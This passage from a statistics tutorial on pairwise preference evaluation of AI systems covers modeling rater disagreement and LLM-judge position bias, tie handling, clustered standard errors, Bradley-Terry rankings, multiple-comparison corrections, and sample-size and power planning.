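When people compare two outputs, though, an item may look hard because the outputs are equally good, the prompt omits who is asking, or raters want different things. In each case the votes split, and GLAD gives the item a low ease. GLAD separates the effects of items from those of raters, but it attributes most of the causes of disagreement to the item.

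### Allowing more than one verdict

*BayesJudge* drops the assumption that every item has one right verdict. It gives each item a preference strength $\theta$, which is positive if A is better, and a tie parameter $\tau$. The shares of raters who favor A, see a tie and favor B are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{\tau}$ and $e^{-\theta}$. With $\theta = 1$ and $\tau = 0$, these shares are 67%, 24% and 9%.

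Each rater's true verdict is a random draw from these shares, and the rater's confusion matrix then determines what they report. Automatic judges have a position bias $\beta$ instead of a confusion matrix. Their preference strength is $\theta + \beta$ when A comes first and $\theta - \beta$ when B does.

Two raters can therefore differ without either being wrong. But all raters draw from the same shares, so the model can't represent a rater's consistent preferences. A confusion matrix can't capture a preference for short answers, because the short answer is A on some items and B on others. The model treats such a rater's verdicts as errors or as ambiguity in the items.

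To separate ambiguity from error, the model also assumes that a rater's error rates don't vary with the item. Suppose votes on an item split 70 to 30. Raters may be divided, or A may be clearly better and raters may make errors 30% of the time. If the same raters are nearly always unanimous on other items, a 30% error rate is very unlikely. That reasoning fails if they make more errors on some items than on others. If raters skim long reports but read short ones properly, the model will wrongly classify the long reports as ambiguous. Zhang, Meng and colleagues therefore recommend the method for fairly uniform tasks in which each rater judges many items.

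### Why forced choices hide ties

The proof that forced choices can't reveal how many raters see a tie takes only a few steps. Let $u$ be the share who see a tie on an item, and let $q$ be the fraction of the others who prefer A. Then $(1-u)q$ of all raters prefer A and $(1-u)(1-q)$ prefer B. If the study records only choices between A and B, the fraction choosing A is

$$\frac{(1-u)q}{(1-u)q + (1-u)(1-q)} = q$$

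The share of ties has canceled out, so every value of $u$ below 1 fits the data equally well. Adding raters would only improve the estimate of $q$. The same is true of every other item, so adding items wouldn't help us estimate how many are ties either.

This version assumes that raters who see a tie don't affect the vote shares. If they instead flip a coin, A's share of the vote is the share of raters who prefer it plus $u/2$, where $u$ is the share who see a tie. Then $u$ can be at most twice the smaller vote share, though any lower value remains possible. With a 60–40 split, up to 80% of raters could be undecided, if the other 20% all prefer A (0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60).

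### Why judging both orders reveals position bias

For an automatic judge, the tie term cancels, so the log-odds of choosing A over B are $2\theta + 2\beta$ when A comes first and $2\theta - 2\beta$ when B comes first. Adding the two and dividing by 4 gives the preference $\theta$, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 4 gives the bias $\beta$. If A always comes first, the data are enough to estimate only the sum $\theta + \beta$, so a strong preference can't be distinguished from a strong bias.

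Suppose a judge picks A over B 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% when B does. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0, so $\theta$ and $\beta$ are both 0.55. Without the bias, the judge would pick A 75% of the time.

A judge usually gives a verdict rather than a probability, so researchers must pool many items to estimate $\beta$ and assume that the bias is the same for all of them. Swapping the order can't reveal a bias toward longer answers, because the same answer is longer in both orders. Zhang, Meng and colleagues suggest extending the model to cover length in the same way, but their extension requires an effect that reverses when the outputs swap places.

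### How well BayesJudge separates the causes

The first test used 1,000 simulated comparisons, with an expert, a novice and two automatic judges. The model's estimates of the human confusion matrices were typically off by about two percentage points per entry. A third rater who always answered A barely affected the other estimates. The model estimated a position bias of 0.01 for the judge that had none, but it underestimated the other judge's bias, giving 1.40 when the true value was 2.0.

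When the researchers replaced every tie with a random choice of A or B, the error in the tie parameter was about ten times as large, which agrees with the proof. But in the simulation, each item had one true verdict and human raters departed from it only by mistake, as in Dawid and Skene's model. The test therefore can't show whether *BayesJudge* distinguishes legitimate differences from errors.

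The second test used SummEval, in which three experts and five crowd workers scored news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Zhang, Meng and colleagues averaged each rater's scores for each summary and counted the higher-scoring summary in a pair as that rater's choice, so no rater compared two summaries directly. They then predicted each rater's choices from the other raters' choices.

| Method | Experts' verdicts predicted | Crowd workers' verdicts predicted |
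|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.8% | 64.7% |
| MACE | 38.0% | 69.1% |
| BayesJudge, people only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| BayesJudge, people and GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Adding one automatic judge made the model much better at predicting experts and much worse at predicting crowd workers. To find out why, the researchers used the confusion matrices estimated with GPT-4o-mini to predict from human verdicts alone. Accuracy was 67.0% for experts and 43.3% for crowd workers, so the change in the matrices explains nearly all of the reversal. Which group looks unreliable depends on which other raters are included, as we'd expect if the two groups want different things and the model can fit only one of them.

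People disagreed more on items where the model was more uncertain, with a correlation of 0.40. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's uncertainty was calculated using those same people's votes.

The position-bias estimates are more useful. On 794 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second, in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall bias toward either position.

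On MT-Bench, where people did compare outputs directly, the model predicted 71.3% of verdicts correctly and the next-best method 67.2%, a difference of only about five verdicts in the small test set.

### Controls to build into a study

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, borrow an idea from manufacturing, where engineers test a gauge by measuring the same parts repeatedly and under different conditions. They divide an automatic judge's preference into the panel's view of the item, the judge's general tendency, the effect of conditions such as a swapped order or a stricter rubric, and a remainder. The remainder includes both random noise and the judge's stable opinion about that item, and only repeated verdicts under the same conditions could separate the two.

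A study with human raters can add six kinds of control.

| Addition | Explanation it tests | Result that would count against that explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat some items for the same rater | taste differences | raters match their own verdicts no more often than one another's |
| Allow ties and record strength of preference | outputs close in quality | most disagreements are between strong preferences for opposite outputs |
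| Compare a system with itself | near-equivalent systems | raters agree clearly more on A against B than on A against A |
| Include a known worse system | careless or unqualified raters | nearly every rater consistently rejects the worse system's outputs |
| Add context for a random half of raters | underspecified prompts | agreement is the same with and without the context |
| Give raters overlapping items | taste groups, or a few careless raters | all pairs of raters agree about equally often |

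In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 experts each judged 30 pairs of paintings twice, and individual experts gave the same verdict both times on 78.3% to 93.3% of pairs. The published counts imply that two different experts agreed on 63% to 70% of pairs, so even the least consistent expert agreed with themselves more often than two experts agreed with each other. This suggests lasting differences between the experts. However, a pair could reappear after only ten others, or about four minutes, so some experts may have remembered their first answer. A gap of days would reduce that risk.

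A tie option and a strength scale are easy to add, but raters use them differently. It helps to measure self-agreement separately for strong and slight preferences. If strong preferences are stable and slight ones are not, the scale probably measures something real.

Comparing a system with itself means generating two outputs for the same prompt and labeling them A and B at random. The true win rate is then one half, so if the analysis often finds a significant winner, the shuffling, the records or the statistics are faulty. Raters may still agree on individual items, because one system can produce a good answer and a bad one. This happened in the study of arguments for banning single-use plastics, where one model wrote everything. That study and the comparison of two sizes of one image generator are the closest examples among the studies described so far, though neither was designed as a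 control. Researchers could also show a few pairs of identical outputs, since a rater who reports a strong preference between them is probably not reading.

Controls with a known worse output are more common. The 2016 translation competition used damaged translations, and *JudgmentBench* used outputs of known relative quality. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts first sorted paintings into high, medium and low quality. For sets of three paintings, one from each level, the ranking from the later comparisons had the right order 92% of the time. So the panel as a whole could see large differences, but an individual expert might still have missed them.

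Including a system known to be worse also helps to interpret the comparison of a system with itself. If raters agree little both when comparing A with A and when comparing A with B, the systems may be close in quality or the raters may be careless. If the same raters agree strongly when comparing A with the worse system, carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason for the low agreement.

For the context test, each item needs at least four raters, two with the context and two without, so that agreement can be measured in both conditions. Changing which raters see the context from item to item prevents one unusual rater from affecting only one condition. All raters should judge the same outputs on the same form, which the 2024 context experiment did not ensure. If agreement doesn't rise, the context may have left out what mattered, so it helps to ask raters what else they wanted to know.

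Having several raters judge the same item leaves fewer verdicts for new items. A compromise is to give everyone the same 50 items and divide the rest among them. With 50 shared items, the agreement rate between two raters has a standard error of about seven percentage points. That is enough to distinguish pairs of raters who agree 80% of the time from pairs who agree half the time, but not to detect subtle differences in taste.

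Unqualified raters may pass all these checks, because someone who rejects a garbled answer may still prefer a confident but false one. The worse outputs should therefore have the kind of fault that raters need to notice in the study. In a comparison of medical answers, for example, the researcher could change a drug dose in an otherwise good answer and see who still prefers it.

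## Testing whether one system is preferred

Suppose two systems answer 200 prompts, three raters choose the better output for each prompt, and system A gets 330 of the 600 votes, or 55%. This lead might reflect a real preference for A, or it might be due to chance in which prompts and raters were chosen. To decide, we test the null hypothesis that A's true win rate $W$ is one half.

Kappa does not test whether one system is preferred, because it can be zero at any win rate. It does affect the precision of the win rate, because it measures how much a second vote on a prompt repeats the first.

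### Majority labels and individual votes

The simplest method is the sign test, which uses one verdict per prompt. McGill University's *The sign test* gives the textbook version: leave out the ties, count the wins for each side, and compare the count with a fair coin. If A wins $a$ prompts and B wins $b$, then for large samples

$$z = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{a + b}}$$

and a $z$ beyond 1.96 in either direction corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. With three raters per prompt, the majority label can serve as the single verdict.

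Reducing each prompt's votes to a majority label discards information. If 55% of raters would choose A on every prompt, a majority of three raters will prefer A on about 57.5% of prompts, and the expected $z$ for 200 prompts is 2.11. Using all 600 votes raises it to 2.46.

The two methods can give opposite winners. Suppose A wins 120 prompts by two votes to one, and B wins the other 80 by three to none. The sign test favors A ($z$ = 2.8), but B has 360 of the 600 votes, and a test on votes favors B ($z$ = 4.3). Both results are correct, because the sign test measures which system wins more prompts, while the test on votes measures which system a randomly chosen rater is more likely to prefer on a randomly chosen prompt. Researchers should decide which of these they want to measure before they see the data.

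### Why 600 votes are worth fewer than 600

The coin-flip formula assumes independent votes, so applying it to all the votes is a mistake, though a common one. It gives a $z$ of 2.45 for 330 votes against 270, but the three votes on each prompt are related because all three raters saw the same two outputs. If A happened to produce an unusually good answer, it probably gained several votes at once.

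To find the right variance, start with a single prompt. If its preference share is $p$, the average of $m$ votes varies around $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/m$. The share $p$ also differs between prompts, so the variance of a prompt's average vote is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{m}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark score in the same way. More votes per prompt shrink only the second part. Since kappa is $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ divided by $W(1-W)$, the first part equals $\kappa W(1-W)$, and $\overline{p(1-p)}$ equals $(1-\kappa)W(1-W)$. Adding the parts and dividing by the number of prompts, $n$, gives

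$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat W) = \frac{W(1-W)}{nm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\kappa\bigr]$$

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses an equivalent expression to check how far related votes on an item affect its sampling plan.

In the example, $W(1-W)$ is 0.2475. If kappa is 0.1, the bracket is 1.2, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and $z$ is 2.25 (p = 0.02). If kappa is 0.5, the bracket is 2, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, and $z$ is 1.74 (p = 0.08). The 600 votes give as much information as 500 independent votes when kappa is 0.1, and as much as 300 when it is 0.5.

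In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine language models used as judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth only about 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges.

Higher agreement among raters makes the result less certain when the win rate and the number of votes stay the same. The table gives $z$ for a 55% win rate on 200 prompts.

| Raters per prompt | Kappa 0 | Kappa 0.1 | Kappa 0.5 |
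|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 2.46 | 2.25 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 4.49 | 3.26 | 1.92 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 4.49 | 2.01 |

Three raters per prompt are enough to make the lead significant when kappa is 0.1, but even ten are not enough when kappa is 0.5. If raters agree closely, the second and third mostly repeat the first one's judgments, and the remaining uncertainty comes from which prompts the researcher happened to choose.

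Hiring careless raters would lower kappa, but it would also shrink the lead and weaken the evidence that the systems differ. Suppose careful raters give A a win rate of 60% with a kappa of 0.5. With three raters on each of 200 prompts, $z$ is 3.5. If half the raters guess instead, kappa falls to 0.12, the win rate to 55%, and $z$ to 2.2.

The formula uses the kappa calculated with raters' choices coded by system. For Blender and DialoGPT on the learners' conversations, coding the choices by screen position instead would inflate the bracketed term from 1.4 to 2.04.

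The standard error for this test can be calculated without kappa. It is the standard deviation of A's share of the votes on each prompt, divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. This is a clustered standard error, which treats the prompt as the unit of evidence. It works even if some prompts have more raters than others, as long as each prompt counts equally.

Prompts can also come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Miller recalculated the standard errors of three question-answering benchmarks to allow for this, and they grew by factors of 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1. Very small correlations can matter when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighboring models in a top ten on a test with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, yet it nearly doubled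 the variance. Correcting for it raised the number of neighboring pairs that the test could not separate from four to six out of nine. The correction makes sense if the 14 subjects represent a wider range of subjects, but it is too strict for a claim about only those 14.

On public comparison sites, clustering by prompt hardly matters, because almost every vote has its own prompt. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, allowed for any correlation within prompts in Chatbot Arena's votes, and the standard errors did not change noticeably. That check doesn't cover correlation between votes by the same user.

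### When a few people do all the rating

So far we have assumed new raters for every prompt. In many studies, five or ten people judge everything, and each has tastes that affect all of their votes. If $m$ raters all judge the same $n$ prompts, the variance of the win rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{nm}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{rater}}$ measures how much raters differ in how often they choose A.

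Suppose five people each judge the same 200 prompts, and A gets 55% of the 1,000 votes. Kappa is 0.1, and the raters' individual rates of choosing A have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Clustering by prompt alone gives a standard error of 1.8 points and a $z$ of 2.7. Including the rater term raises the standard error to 4.8 points and lowers $z$ to 1.0. The usual cutoff of 1.96 is also too low with so few raters. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error would be 4.5 points, because five people are a small sample of everyone who might have rated. If 1,000 different people had cast one vote each, $z$ would be 2.7 again.

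This happened in the short-story study, which had seven student raters. They preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o overall in at least 99.9% of 10,000 resamples of the story pairs, but the preference was not significant once the analysis also allowed for differences between raters. The study is therefore strong evidence that these seven students preferred GPT-5, but weak evidence that readers in general do. Of the 18 comparisons in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, ten were significant when the researchers resampled only the story pairs.

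Resampling raters works the same way as resampling prompts. The analyst draws raters at random with replacement, keeps all the votes of each rater drawn, recalculates the win rate, and repeats this thousands of times. Drawing both prompts and raters in each resample accounts for both sources of uncertainty.

The alternative is a mixed-effects logistic model, which the short-story study also used:

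$$\log\frac{P(\text{A chosen})}{P(\text{B chosen})} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_a$$

Here $u_i$ is how much prompt $i$ favors A, $v_a$ is how much rater $a$ favors A, and both vary around zero. The test is whether $\beta_0$ differs from zero. This model can handle an uneven design in which some raters judge 10 items and others 200. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends such models whenever raters or pairs of outputs have several judgments each, and treating judgments as simple independent draws when each rater gives only one.

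Converting $\beta_0$ to a percentage gives A's win rate for a typical rater on a typical prompt, which can differ from its win rate over all votes. For example, a $\beta_0$ of 0.4 means that a typical rater chooses A on a typical prompt 60% of the time. If prompts and raters together have a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds scale, A wins only about 57% of all votes.

*PLURAL* (2026) used this kind of statistical model to compare a language model trained on values from different countries with an ordinary one. Raters in India, Brazil and Japan chose the values-trained model with an estimated probability of 0.66 ($z$ = 4.26). The analysis allowed for differences between participants, questions and countries. However, three countries are too few to estimate how much countries vary, so the overall figure is less representative of countries outside the study.

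Taking raters into account usually makes results less certain. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), tracking each rater's behavior across items produced higher p-values. On DICES, a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, doing so also raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100.

### Dropping, splitting and modeling ties

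How ties are handled can change the conclusion. Suppose there are 200 prompts with one rater each, so the votes are independent. A wins 62, B wins 40, and 98 are ties.

| Treatment of ties | Counts for the test | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 62 to 40 | 2.18 | 0.03 |
| Split them evenly and treat them as choices | 111 to 89 | 1.56 | 0.12 |
| Split them in proportion to the wins | 121.6 to 78.4 | 3.05 | 0.002 |
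| Model them (Davidson, 1970) | 62, 40 and 98 ties | 2.19 | 0.03 |

The proportional split is wrong because it adds 98 preferences that no rater expressed and counts them as evidence. The market researchers Baumgardner and Tatham call it especially dangerous because it can easily make equal products look different.

The even split has a subtler fault. Counting a tie as half a win is a reasonable way to describe the result, and AI companies do it. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, adds half the ties to the wins when it calculates a win rate. The fault lies in using the coin-flip variance afterward. A coin flip adds a full point to one side or the other, while a tie always adds half a point to each, so it varies less. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the shares of all votes for A and B, the correct variance of $P_A - P_B$ is about

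$$\frac{P_A + P_B - (P_A - P_B)^2}{n}$$

In the example, this gives a $z$ of 2.20, almost the same as dropping the ties.

Davidson's model also gives nearly the same answer. Among votes that are not ties, A wins with the same probability as in a model without ties (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*). With only two systems, the separate tie parameter accounts for the number of ties, so the test of equal strength depends only on the wins.

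*A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties* (Bian, McAleer and Wong, 2010) argues that dropping ties wastes information. Its test compares $a - b$ with its distribution when ties can occur. In simulations with ten pairs, about half of them ties, the trinomial test detected a true preference of 40% to 10% in 31% of samples, compared with 19% for the sign test. But much of this gain arises because the sign test is too strict in tiny samples. When there was no preference, the sign test gave a false alarm 1.3% of the time and the trinomial test 3.3%, although both were allowed 5%. In large samples, both tests use nearly the same $z$, so the choice matters little for a typical comparison of AI systems.

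A better objection to dropping ties is that it can hide how small the preference is. Adding a million zero differences (ties) to a dataset would leave the sign test's result unchanged, according to course notes from the University of Minnesota. With 62 wins, 40 losses and a million ties, p would still be 0.03, but A's win rate would be 50.001% with ties counted as half. So the share of ties belongs in the report next to the p-value.

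A low share of ties does not prove that people can tell the systems apart. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues call it well established that many people report a preference between identical samples even when they can answer "no preference". They propose comparing the results with those for identical samples, much like comparing a system with itself.

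When several raters judge each prompt, a convenient method is to score each vote as 1, ½ or 0, average the scores for each prompt, and use the standard deviation of those averages. This handles ties and the correlation between votes on the same prompt.

### Ranking many systems

With many systems, researchers usually fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system one score $\xi$. The probability that system $i$ beats system $j$ is

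$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_j - \xi_i}}$$

Only differences between scores matter, so one system's score can be fixed at any value. Under the model, odds also multiply. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 in each case, so A's odds of beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is a 69% chance.

Software finds the scores that make the observed votes most likely. At those scores, each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 votes to 40. A has 120 wins, B has 100 and C has 80. The fitted scores are 0.27, 0 and −0.27, which predict that A beats B 57% of the time and C 63% of the time. The fitted scores reproduce each system's total wins exactly, but not the 60–40 result of any pair.

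Margins of victory affect the ranking. In the 2020 chatbot study, Blender won more pairings on the hand-written prompts than any other system, but Lee and colleagues found that it came fifth in a Bradley-Terry ranking, probably because many of its wins were narrow.

The scores also combine direct and indirect evidence. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, analyzes the choices of 303 students between six universities, using a model closely related to Bradley-Terry. In the direct comparison, 140 students preferred St. Gallen, 135 preferred Milan, and 28 were undecided. Yet the model puts St. Gallen significantly ahead ($z$ = 1.98), mainly because St. Gallen did better than Milan against the other universities. That $z$ is calculated as if all the choices were independent, although each student made up to 15 of them, and much of Cattelan's review covers models that drop this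 assumption. More recently, *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) adds terms to Bradley-Terry for each listener's tendency to favor one position and for their own view of each system.

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ranked models using votes from the site of that name. The site showed some pairs more often than others, so they weighted each vote by the inverse of the pair's chance of being chosen. They calculated margins of error with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model does not describe the votes exactly. They also tried a bootstrap, but the sandwich intervals were narrower in large samples.

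They then calculated intervals wide enough that, with 95% probability, every model's score falls inside its own interval. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. If three models have intervals of 1210–1230, 1200–1215 and 1180–1195, the first two share rank 1 and the last has rank 3. This method rarely ranks a model too low but often ranks one too high.

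The published method treats votes as independent, although about 90,000 users cast the 240,000 votes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million votes from the site and found about 1.7 times as much variation as independent votes would produce under the model. Standard errors that ignore this extra variation are about 23% too small.

The same study found that Bradley-Terry is least accurate for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that weren't ties, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that near-copies differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more reliably. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard's order, but a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should compare the two directly.

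The treatment of ties also matters more in a ranking than in a test of two systems. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts when they dropped ties, but 1.21 times when they used Davidson's model and 1.19 times when they counted ties as half wins.

### Correcting for many tests

Ten systems form 45 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two significant differences on average even if all ten were equally good. The 2020 chatbot study tested 108 pairs across all five prompt sets and found 61 significant differences, when about five would be expected if no systems differed. Most of the 61 are probably real, but on the three weakest sets only 12 of 40 pairs differed significantly, and about two of the 40 would be expected to do so by chance.

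Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/$k$, where $k$ is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/($k$ − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It compares the $r$th smallest p-value with $0.05r/k$ and counts every result up to the last one that passes as significant.

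Of the p-values 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.045 and 0.3, four are significant without correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg and two with Holm. Holm suits a claim that one particular system is better, and Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad search for differences worth following up. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either correction across all pairs, so that researchers can't weaken it by counting only the comparisons they report.

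### How few votes can change the winner

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. There are too many sets to try them all, so they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models' scores, removed the votes with the largest effects, and refitted the scores. The refit confirms every change they report, though the search may miss smaller sets.

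| Comparison | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human raters | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

In both of the Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Removing the two votes moved it from second place to first, above another version of GPT-4. Upsets like these have the largest effect because a vote changes a score in proportion to how unlikely its result was. If a model has a 95% chance of beating an opponent, a loss moves its score about 19 times as far as a win.

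Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert raters and carefully designed prompts. Those may help, but MT-Bench also compares only six models, and Huang and colleagues found that a ranking is harder to overturn when the gap in scores is larger. Basketball has no raters, yet removing 17 games still swaps its top two teams, so a small gap between competitors is enough to make a ranking fragile.

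Confidence intervals don't always reveal such close races. On some leaderboards, a single system led even after allowing for sampling error, but removing a small share of votes still ended its lead. Random error and dependence on a few unusual votes are different problems, and both are worth checking for.

The same check is easy with two systems. In the tie example, A led by 62 to 40. Removing three of A's wins makes the result nonsignificant, but 23 must be removed before B takes the lead. Any result with a p-value just below 0.05 normally loses significance this easily.

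### What a significant result leaves open

A significant result applies to the population from which the prompts and raters came. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. If the researcher chose the prompts by hand, nobody knows exactly what that larger set is. A preference for one system on programming questions doesn't establish a preference for it on poetry, however small the p-value.

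In *PLURAL*, the trained model's estimated win rate was 72% in India and 71% in Japan, but 58% in Brazil, which was not significantly above 50%. A significant result in one country and a nonsignificant one in another can easily come from the same true preference, so showing that Brazilian raters differ would require testing the difference between countries directly.

The test also cannot show why raters preferred a system. Length alone might explain Blender's significant win over the much shorter human replies. Chatbot Arena's "style control" addresses this by adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model:

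$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ wins})}{P(j \text{ wins})} = \xi_i - \xi_j + \gamma\,(\text{length}_i - \text{length}_j) + \dots$$

If A wins 60% of votes, its log-odds of winning are 0.41. Suppose A's answers are longer and the length term accounts for 0.30 of that 0.41. The remaining 0.11 means A would win about 53% of votes between answers of equal length.

A longer answer may be longer because it contains something useful. Adjusting for length then removes part of what raters rightly valued, so the adjusted figure isn't automatically better. The votes alone also don't show whether A would still lead if its answers were shorter. A researcher could test this by having both systems write to the same length and running the comparison again.

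## Sample size, equivalence and repeatable rankings

A study with too few votes can miss a real preference. Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when the systems differ by a given amount. Researchers conventionally aim for at least 80% power.

### How many judgments are enough

Suppose A's true win rate is 55%, and every judgment comes from a different rater on a different prompt, so the judgments are independent. If the systems were equal, the win rate over 780 judgments would have a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, so A's lead becomes significant at about 53.5%. The observed win rate actually varies around 55%, with the same standard deviation, and it exceeds 53.5% about 80% of the time. The general formula is

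$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{W(1-W)}}{W - 0.5}\right)^2$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The last column below gives the chance that 100 judgments produce a significant lead for the better system.

| True win rate | Judgments needed for 80% power | Power with 100 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 4% |
| 52% | 4,900 | 7% |
| 55% | 780 | 18% |
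| 60% | 190 | 54% |
| 65% | 85 | 87% |

Ties and repeated votes on the same prompt increase the required sample size. If 35% of verdicts are ties and the analysis drops them, it takes 1,200 verdicts to get 780 choices. With three raters per prompt, correcting for repeated votes raises the requirement from 780 votes to about 940 if kappa is 0.1, and to about 1,570 if kappa is 0.5.

The number of raters also limits how small a difference a study can detect. If raters' individual rates of choosing A have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power takes at least 32 raters, however many prompts each judges.

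Kraus and Kroll advise planning for the wider spread of answers that subjective tasks produce. This advice applies directly to rating scales. With one forced choice per prompt, the spread depends only on the win rate, so disagreement raises the required sample size mainly by moving the win rate closer to 50%.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. With 100 judgments, a lead is significant only if one system wins at least 60. A system with a true win rate of 55% therefore has a significant lead only when its observed win rate is at least 60%, which is at least double its true lead. If the better system's true win rate is 52%, about one in seven significant results favors the worse system.

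### Underpowered studies

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed 117 comparisons that used human rating scales, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language technology. Most experiments (69%) had 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. Simulations based on larger datasets showed that three raters and 100 items are usually too few to detect a true difference between systems unless it is at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

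Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, analyzed 4,004 comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft. Raters scored translations from 0 to 100, and each system in a comparison had about 600 scores. For each language direction, the researchers found the score difference above which at least 95% of comparisons were significant. In the ten directions with the most comparisons, this threshold ranged from 1.0 to 4.4 points. The median difference between systems was below the threshold in nine of the ten, and at most about a quarter of the comparisons were significant.

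The number of judgments needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting half the difference takes four times as many judgments. Wei and colleagues incorrectly describe this growth as exponential. Using automatic scores to reduce the noise helped little. In two of three datasets, even a perfect automatic score would have made each human judgment only as informative as 1.2 to 1.3 judgments without it.

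Power can be low even when raters agree well, because the result also depends on which articles are in the test. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers checked which facts from a reference summary appeared in machine-written summaries. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.76. But when two systems were only 1 to 2 points apart on an automatic measure of overlap with the reference, power was about 20% with 100 articles and about 50% with 500.

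Liu and colleagues also surveyed 55 summarization papers from 2022. Thirty-nine included a human evaluation and 27 of those tested for significance, but none reported a power analysis.

Practice has changed little since then. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined human evaluations of long generated texts in conference papers from 2023 to 2025, and read 284 of the papers in full. They found no study that used a power analysis to choose its sample size. The median study had 170 samples, and the most common number of raters was three. A pairwise comparison with three votes on each of 170 prompts and a kappa of 0.1 would have a 54% chance of detecting a 55% win rate.

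### Planning by simulation

The formula above doesn't work when a few people judge many items each, or when a study ranks many systems. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends simulation instead. The researcher assumes a true win rate and how much prompts and raters vary, simulates thousands of studies, and runs the planned test on each. Power is the share of these studies with a significant result in the right direction. Since the assumptions are partly guesses, it makes sense to try a range of them.

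The paper advises against calculating power from the observed result. This calculation adds no information beyond the p-value, because a result with p = 0.05 always gives about 50% power.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription*, planned a listening study this way to compare 24 systems that turn piano recordings into sheet music. Listeners heard an original recording and computer playback of two transcriptions, then chose the closer match. Each listener made 30 choices. In the simulations, a study was successful if its ranking and top five were stable and different ways of combining the votes agreed.

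| Listeners | Choices | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,200 | 76% |
| 60 | 1,800 | 87% |
| 80 | 2,400 | 92% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 95% |

The target was 90%, so 80 listeners would have been enough. Wang and colleagues aimed for 100 in case some dropped out or gave poor answers, and got 106.

The study can have a good chance of recovering the ranking without being able to separate every pair of systems. Its 3,180 choices average fewer than 12 for each of the 276 pairs. The fitted scores imply that the second-best system would beat the third 52.4% of the time, and confirming that directly would take about 3,300 judgments of those two systems alone. The overall ranking was easier to recover because the systems differed widely, with the best expected to beat the worst about 98% of the time.

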